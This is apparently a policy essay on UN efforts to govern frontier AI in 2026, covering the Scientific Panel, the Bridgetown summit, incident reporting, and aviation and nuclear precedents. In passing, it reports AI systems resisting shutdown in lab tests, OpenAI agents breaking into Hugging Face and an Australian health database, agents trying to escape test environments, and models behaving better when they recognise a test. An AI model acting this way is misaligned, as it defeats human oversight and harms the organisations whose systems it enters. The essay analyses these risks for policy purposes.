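His criticism of voluntary pauses only partly applies to OpenAI's. The September pause lasted about eleven days, which is 5–10% of the time it takes, by the Panel's figures, for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double. Its effect on the pace of the whole field was negligible. But a company that pauses to repair its own safeguards can achieve something without its rivals' cooperation. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough, because the account of them comes from OpenAI itself.

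### Objections to the warning

Many people who worry about children and AI dislike talk of existential threats. Officials have limited time, and preparing for a catastrophe may leave them less of it to help a girl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her. AI companies might even prefer to discuss existential threats, because nobody can sue them over a disaster that hasn't happened. Guterres's speeches give this objection some support. He spoke about children at length in Geneva, but Xinhua's account of the September press conference doesn't mention them.

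Governments acted to protect children in 2026, which suggests that warnings about AI escaping human control were not a serious distraction. EU negotiators agreed to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect, and Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws. Governments might have done more without the warnings, but nobody has shown that. Some measures would help with both problems. An independent body with early access to a new model could test how it talks to a lonely teenager and whether it obeys instructions. The two tests would need different specialists, so a small regulator might still have to choose between them.

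A more technical objection is that the worst incidents happened in tests, or that people contained them. The Panel's examples of systems resisting a shutdown come from laboratories, where researchers can set up situations that would seldom arise in ordinary use. Tests are also meant to find faults, and a company that stops work when it finds one is arguably doing its job.

This is a good reason not to treat a laboratory result as a forecast. It is less convincing about the July break-in, because Hugging Face is a real company that OpenAI had no right to experiment on. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so tests may understate the danger. People can only report the incidents they notice. The objection would be stronger if outsiders could see the records of how agents behave in ordinary use, but the companies keep most of those records internal.

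Experts' forecasts differ widely, which is a further reason for doubt. The economic forecasts the Panel collected range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold. Views on when AI will surpass people differ almost as widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

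However, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve so explosively that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. If a sceptic thinks there is that much chance of it happening in little more than two years, disagreement about dates is a poor reason to do nothing. His figure isn't an estimate of losing control, since people might keep control of a system more capable than they are. But the Panel says that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems don't yet exist, and researchers would need time to develop them.

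How much governments should do under this uncertainty depends on the consequences of being wrong. Requiring companies to report serious incidents imposes little burden, and the reports would be useful even if progress stalled next year. An international halt to training would do far more harm, partly because it would delay medicines and tutors that people need. It would therefore require much stronger evidence than the Panel has so far.

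## How the UN could turn the call into rules

On 23 November, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a shared framework for managing the risks of AI. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies building powerful AI must be accountable for it. Anyone acting on either request will start from the UN's existing mandate, panel of scientists and yearly meeting.

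### The Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue

The mandate comes from the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. States promised in the Compact to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Compact also covers internet access, data and online safety. It is a political commitment, so no court can enforce it. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

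The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 and agreed unanimously on how they would work, according to *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site SecurityLab. The Panel's 40 experts began three-year terms in February 2026. Guterres stressed in Geneva that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company.

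Besides its preliminary report, the Panel publishes short briefs on subjects such as AI agents and loss of control. It can work fairly fast. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, it had published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. But the Panel can't demand a company's records or question its engineers, and its job is to inform policy without prescribing it.

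Governments discuss the Panel's findings at the Dialogue. SecurityLab counted 163 states at the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where companies, researchers and campaigners also took part. Guterres later said it was the first discussion of AI anywhere for 111 of the countries, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026). That is an achievement, but the format limits what the meeting can do. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take more than 13 hours. The Dialogue can't adopt a treaty or set a standard, and governments can ignore what they hear there.

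### A vote on open models

States have since disagreed over a resolution meant to support both bodies. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

One of the main disputes was over a paragraph saying that open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen a country's digital sovereignty. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and put self-reliance above a wide choice of products and partners. Britain said each state should decide for itself which kind of AI suited it. Both also opposed writing some results of the first Dialogue into a resolution, which they thought went beyond what states had agreed. The EU, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan worried that the draft would reopen or duplicate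 existing UN work. China supported the draft, SecurityLab reported.

Russia's argument about cost is reasonable, because a country that can't afford to train a large model can download one, run it on its own computers and keep its citizens' medical records in the country. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, even from offenders who use it to make abuse images. Any global rule on AI would have to account for both.

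According to *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his country would keep lobbying for it. The draft will not be binding if it passes, but the vote is still a bad sign for Guterres's timetable. In August 2025 every state could accept the Panel and the Dialogue, but fifteen months later only 41% of the UN's members voted for a text supporting them.

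### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

Guterres worded his request in two ways on the same day. In his speech, he called on states to develop the framework "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Talking to reporters at the close, he asked states to "begin discussions" on one. A year is very little time to finish those discussions, but a government could do almost nothing until next autumn and still claim to have met the second request.

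The framework would also be voluntary, and so weaker than the word "rules" suggests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own arrangements for AI safety. Its name resembles that of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that the American standards institute NIST published in 2023. No parliament needs to ratify a voluntary text, which makes a one-year deadline less unrealistic.

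More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities, safety institutes and campaign groups took part in the summit, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to use and manage AI.

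At the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres repeated his request for a framework and said of the companies, "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," according to Xinhua. He also warned about AI on the battlefield, falsehoods that make peace agreements harder to reach, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. He said the countries with the most capable AI carried the most responsibility.

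The Security Council is the only UN body that can pass decisions binding on every member. The United States and China could each veto a decision to make the framework binding, and nearly all the companies Guterres had in mind are based in one of those two countries.

When asked in Bridgetown whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it should. At present the bank would probably have to sue a foreign company, perhaps in a foreign court, and prove what the agent did from records that the company holds. States could agree to a modest rule that companies must keep such records and hand them over, which would be more useful to the bank than a general statement that power must be accountable.

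### The framework, part by part

Guterres's requests come down to four things: common baselines, common methods of evaluation, reporting of incidents, and independent oversight.

A baseline is the minimum standard that every frontier AI system would have to meet, wherever its developer is based. States would first have to decide which systems count, perhaps by the computing power used to train them or by their scores on agreed tests. Then they would list the required safeguards. For example, developers might have to be able to stop a running model within a set time, and states could use OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds as a starting point for debate. The list would be short enough for a small ministry to copy into a law or a contract.

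States might agree only on what the leading companies already do, in which case the list would change nothing. A threshold also goes out of date. If it is based on computing power, it will not cover a later model that does the same things with less.

Common methods of evaluation would let one country use another's test results. Even within child-safety testing, KORA and SAFE-Teen counted failures differently, so their results cannot be compared directly. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and shared terms, according to Xinhua. States would have to supply trained testers, computers and speakers of their own languages, and companies would have to give the testers access.

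Child-safety researchers found chatbots weaker in Urdu than in English. According to allAfrica, the Panel wrote in its capacity-building brief, published the day before the summit, that AI models perform far worse, and sometimes less safely, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

States would also have to decide whether to publish the shared tests. Keeping them secret would make it harder for companies to train their models to pass, but most governments would then have to trust results they can't check. Some tests would be too dangerous to share with all 193 member governments, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

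For incident reporting, states would need a definition of a serious incident, a legal duty to report one, and an office that reads the reports and warns others. Guterres wants near misses included. A near miss might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails only because an engineer happened to unplug a connection. Because no one is hurt, people outside the company don't hear about it, and another company may set up the same test.

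Some incidents become public only when a politician mentions them. On 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia has specialists who can investigate such incidents, but a warning does little good in a country with no one to act on it. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

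Independent oversight is the vaguest part. Guterres has said it should be credible, but not whether it should be done by a new UN agency, a network of national institutes or a group of private auditors. The overseer would need a legal right of access to companies' models, records and staff, which only the governments where the companies are based can grant. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so they could keep inspectors away from much of the world's frontier AI. If the framework isn't regulation, an overseer that finds a company has ignored a safeguard can only publish the finding and hope that a government acts on it.

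### How pilots came to report their mistakes

Guterres told both the Geneva meeting and the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. The history of aviation partly supports this claim, but the industry learned from near misses in nearly the opposite way to the one he describes.

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

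The American government set up a system for reporting aviation mistakes in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake, or sees one, sends a report to the space agency NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA's analysts read it and may ring the sender for details. They remove the names and send out an alert if others could be in danger. In return, the FAA generally won't fine people who report their mistakes or suspend their licences, if they report within ten days and the mistake was unintentional, wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident.

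Pilots send in reports because they expect protection from punishment. That protection matters to them only because the FAA could otherwise take away their licences. Most AI engineers have no licence to lose, and few companies would face a penalty for a near miss, so the same offer from governments would attract few reports. Governments would first have to create a duty to report, with a penalty for not reporting.

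Guterres wants more openness about near misses, which could clash with his wish to hold companies to account. A company's lawyers will advise it to write down as little as possible if any report could be used in a lawsuit. Aviation handles this by protecting people who report mistakes, while leaving the airline and the manufacturer liable when people die. The same approach would probably work for AI. An engineer who reported that an agent nearly escaped would be safe from punishment, but the company would still have to pay if another agent emptied a bank's accounts.

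Rules cannot remove every difference between aviation and AI. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its model misbehaved. Pilots also have an unusually good reason to care about the safety of their aircraft because they are on board.

International aviation rules have force because governments can restrict foreign airlines, a mechanism Guterres didn't mention. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits governments, but only governments can ground aircraft. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace, and the United States restricts those from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. An airline that wants to fly to Paris or New York therefore has a reason to meet the standards, even if its own government is lax.

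President Macron proposed something similar for AI in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, before they could sell in a market. This seems the most promising way to get companies to follow a voluntary framework, because it needs neither a treaty nor the Security Council. Whether it works depends on which countries join. A company might rebuild a model to keep selling to the EU's 450 million people, but it wouldn't do so for Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000.

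Nuclear energy is a poorer comparison than aviation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Their power comes from treaties, and the agency can report a state to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. But these inspections don't assess whether a reactor is safe to live near, which is mainly a matter for national regulators.

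Nuclear energy also didn't earn trust by holding reactor makers to account. Under the main international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator of a plant pays for an accident and the company that built the reactor generally doesn't. Applied to AI, that principle would make a hospital or school pay for harm caused by a chatbot it used and spare the company that made the chatbot, which is surely not what Guterres wants.

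Uranium is also much easier to count than software. An inspector can weigh fuel and seal a container, but a model is a file that can be copied perfectly onto a few disks. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily, since these are large and expensive and use a lot of electricity.

The nuclear precedent offers some encouragement about the deadline. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, states had adopted a convention that requires governments to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border. It took them only five months because the text was narrow and the accident had frightened them. If any part of the AI framework is ready by November 2027, it will probably be the rules for reporting incidents.

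### Where governments stand

The United States is the largest obstacle. At the Security Council's meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that he also said the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told the meeting that this progress brought risks.

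The United States has the most AI and so the most to lose from shared control, but the risk of censorship is a better argument for its position. Many of the UN's members censor their citizens, and they could press a body that checks what chatbots may tell a child to check what chatbots say about a government too. China's regulator already does both in one procedure. Voters also couldn't remove a UN agency that regulated AI badly, as they can a national government.

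That argument is strong against a world regulator with power over content but much weaker against a duty to warn other countries about a runaway agent, and the United States seems to accept the difference. In September it made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, and it also planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. It is apparently willing to talk about AI safety as long as the UN isn't in charge of it. The Center on International Cooperation says AI governance is now moving at three levels: deals like the one between the United States and China, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN's own processes.

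China takes the opposite line in public. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give development and security equal weight, and in the November committee debate China defended a central role for the UN. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses. Neither statement, as reported, addresses whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese model before release, which would be the real test of its commitment.

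Russia wants people to keep control of AI but told the Council that each state should decide its own controls. It also wants any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, which would let a single government block a result.

European governments are the most willing to work through the UN, though they don't want it to start over. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the September meeting and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, emphasised transparency from AI companies and preparation for accidents. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the European Commission has signed and 32 states had joined by 20 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit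 on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

A coalition like this could write the framework without the two leading powers and wait for them to join. Until they joined, most frontier developers wouldn't have to follow its rules at home. Whether developers followed the rules abroad would depend on the coalition's willingness to shut them out of its markets, and few governments would find it easy to switch off a tool that their hospitals and tax offices relied on.

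An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" because of the rivalry between the United States and China. That seems right about a binding treaty that covers everything, but it is too pessimistic about incident reports and shared tests, which rivals have managed in aviation for decades.

The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a few states can block a large majority. In mid-November, about 100 countries pushed in Geneva for negotiations on a binding agreement and failed, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A week later, Guterres again called for negotiations to start and said that only humans should ever decide to use nuclear weapons. His AI framework avoids this dispute because the Bridgetown discussions, like the Dialogue, excluded military uses. But the same model can write a school timetable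 and help choose a military target, so this exclusion will be hard to maintain.

### Computing power and the Global Fund

The immediate difficulty for many developing countries is that they can't test AI and often can't afford to run it. Mottley told the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. For example, several Caribbean states might pay for one data centre together, and a university in Bridgetown could book a week on it to test how a chatbot answers children in Bajan, the local creole. The states would have to agree who gets priority, who pays for the electricity and who replaces the chips when they go out of date in a few years.

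Guterres proposes a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In Geneva he compared private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, with public investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, which he called "a rounding error". He gave no target for the Fund. One per cent of that private investment would be about $5 billion.

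Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that he repeated his promise of recommendations for the Fund at a conference in Shanghai later in July, but in Bridgetown the Fund was still a proposal. The training network has made more visible progress, and China is among the countries that have nominated centres for it. Nominating an existing centre is cheaper than paying into a fund.

It isn't clear who would pay for the fund. The Trump administration has cut US funding for the UN. AI companies might contribute, because a country with more computing power and trained staff will buy more AI. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the global South. A fund that relied on such donors might spend heavily on AI and little on testing it. States could guard against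 this by reserving a share of the money for safety work from the start.

Mottley also wants small states to have a way to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". This is feasible for a chatbot that runs in the company's data centre, because the contract could require the company to stop serving the country within minutes of a request. It wouldn't work for an open model that people had already downloaded. Cutting off a model could also do harm if the country's clinics used it to read scans, so the contract would need to list which services would stay on.

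### After 31 December

Guterres's ten years in office end on 31 December, and the UN has not chosen his successor. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation. To be recommended, a candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

On 30 November the Council held its tenth secret straw poll. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade agency, had the most support. Eleven members were in favour and four against, but two of the four were permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, only one of them a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and so knows more about international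 inspections than the other candidates, had more votes against than for.

The Charter doesn't specify what happens if the Council fails to agree on Guterres's successor (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). Officials have been preparing for an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term, according to *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026).

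The Panel and the Dialogue should survive the change of Secretary-General, because they rest on a General Assembly decision and the Panel's members have more than two years left to serve. The framework is less secure because it is so far only a request from Guterres, with no resolution, draft text or negotiator. He has said he will advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", but the successor can set other priorities. A caretaker would have even less standing to press the United States and China for a framework that neither has asked for.

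Member states don't need a Secretary-General to take up the call. Barbados, Norway or Finland could put a resolution to the Assembly that names a negotiator and sets a date for a first draft. The second Dialogue, which UNRIC reports is due in New York in May 2027, would be the natural place to discuss that draft. The Panel's first full report is also due in 2027 and could supply the evidence if it came out in time. Guterres's one-year deadline falls in November 2027, six months after the Dialogue, and member states will almost certainly miss it if delegates have no draft to discuss in May.
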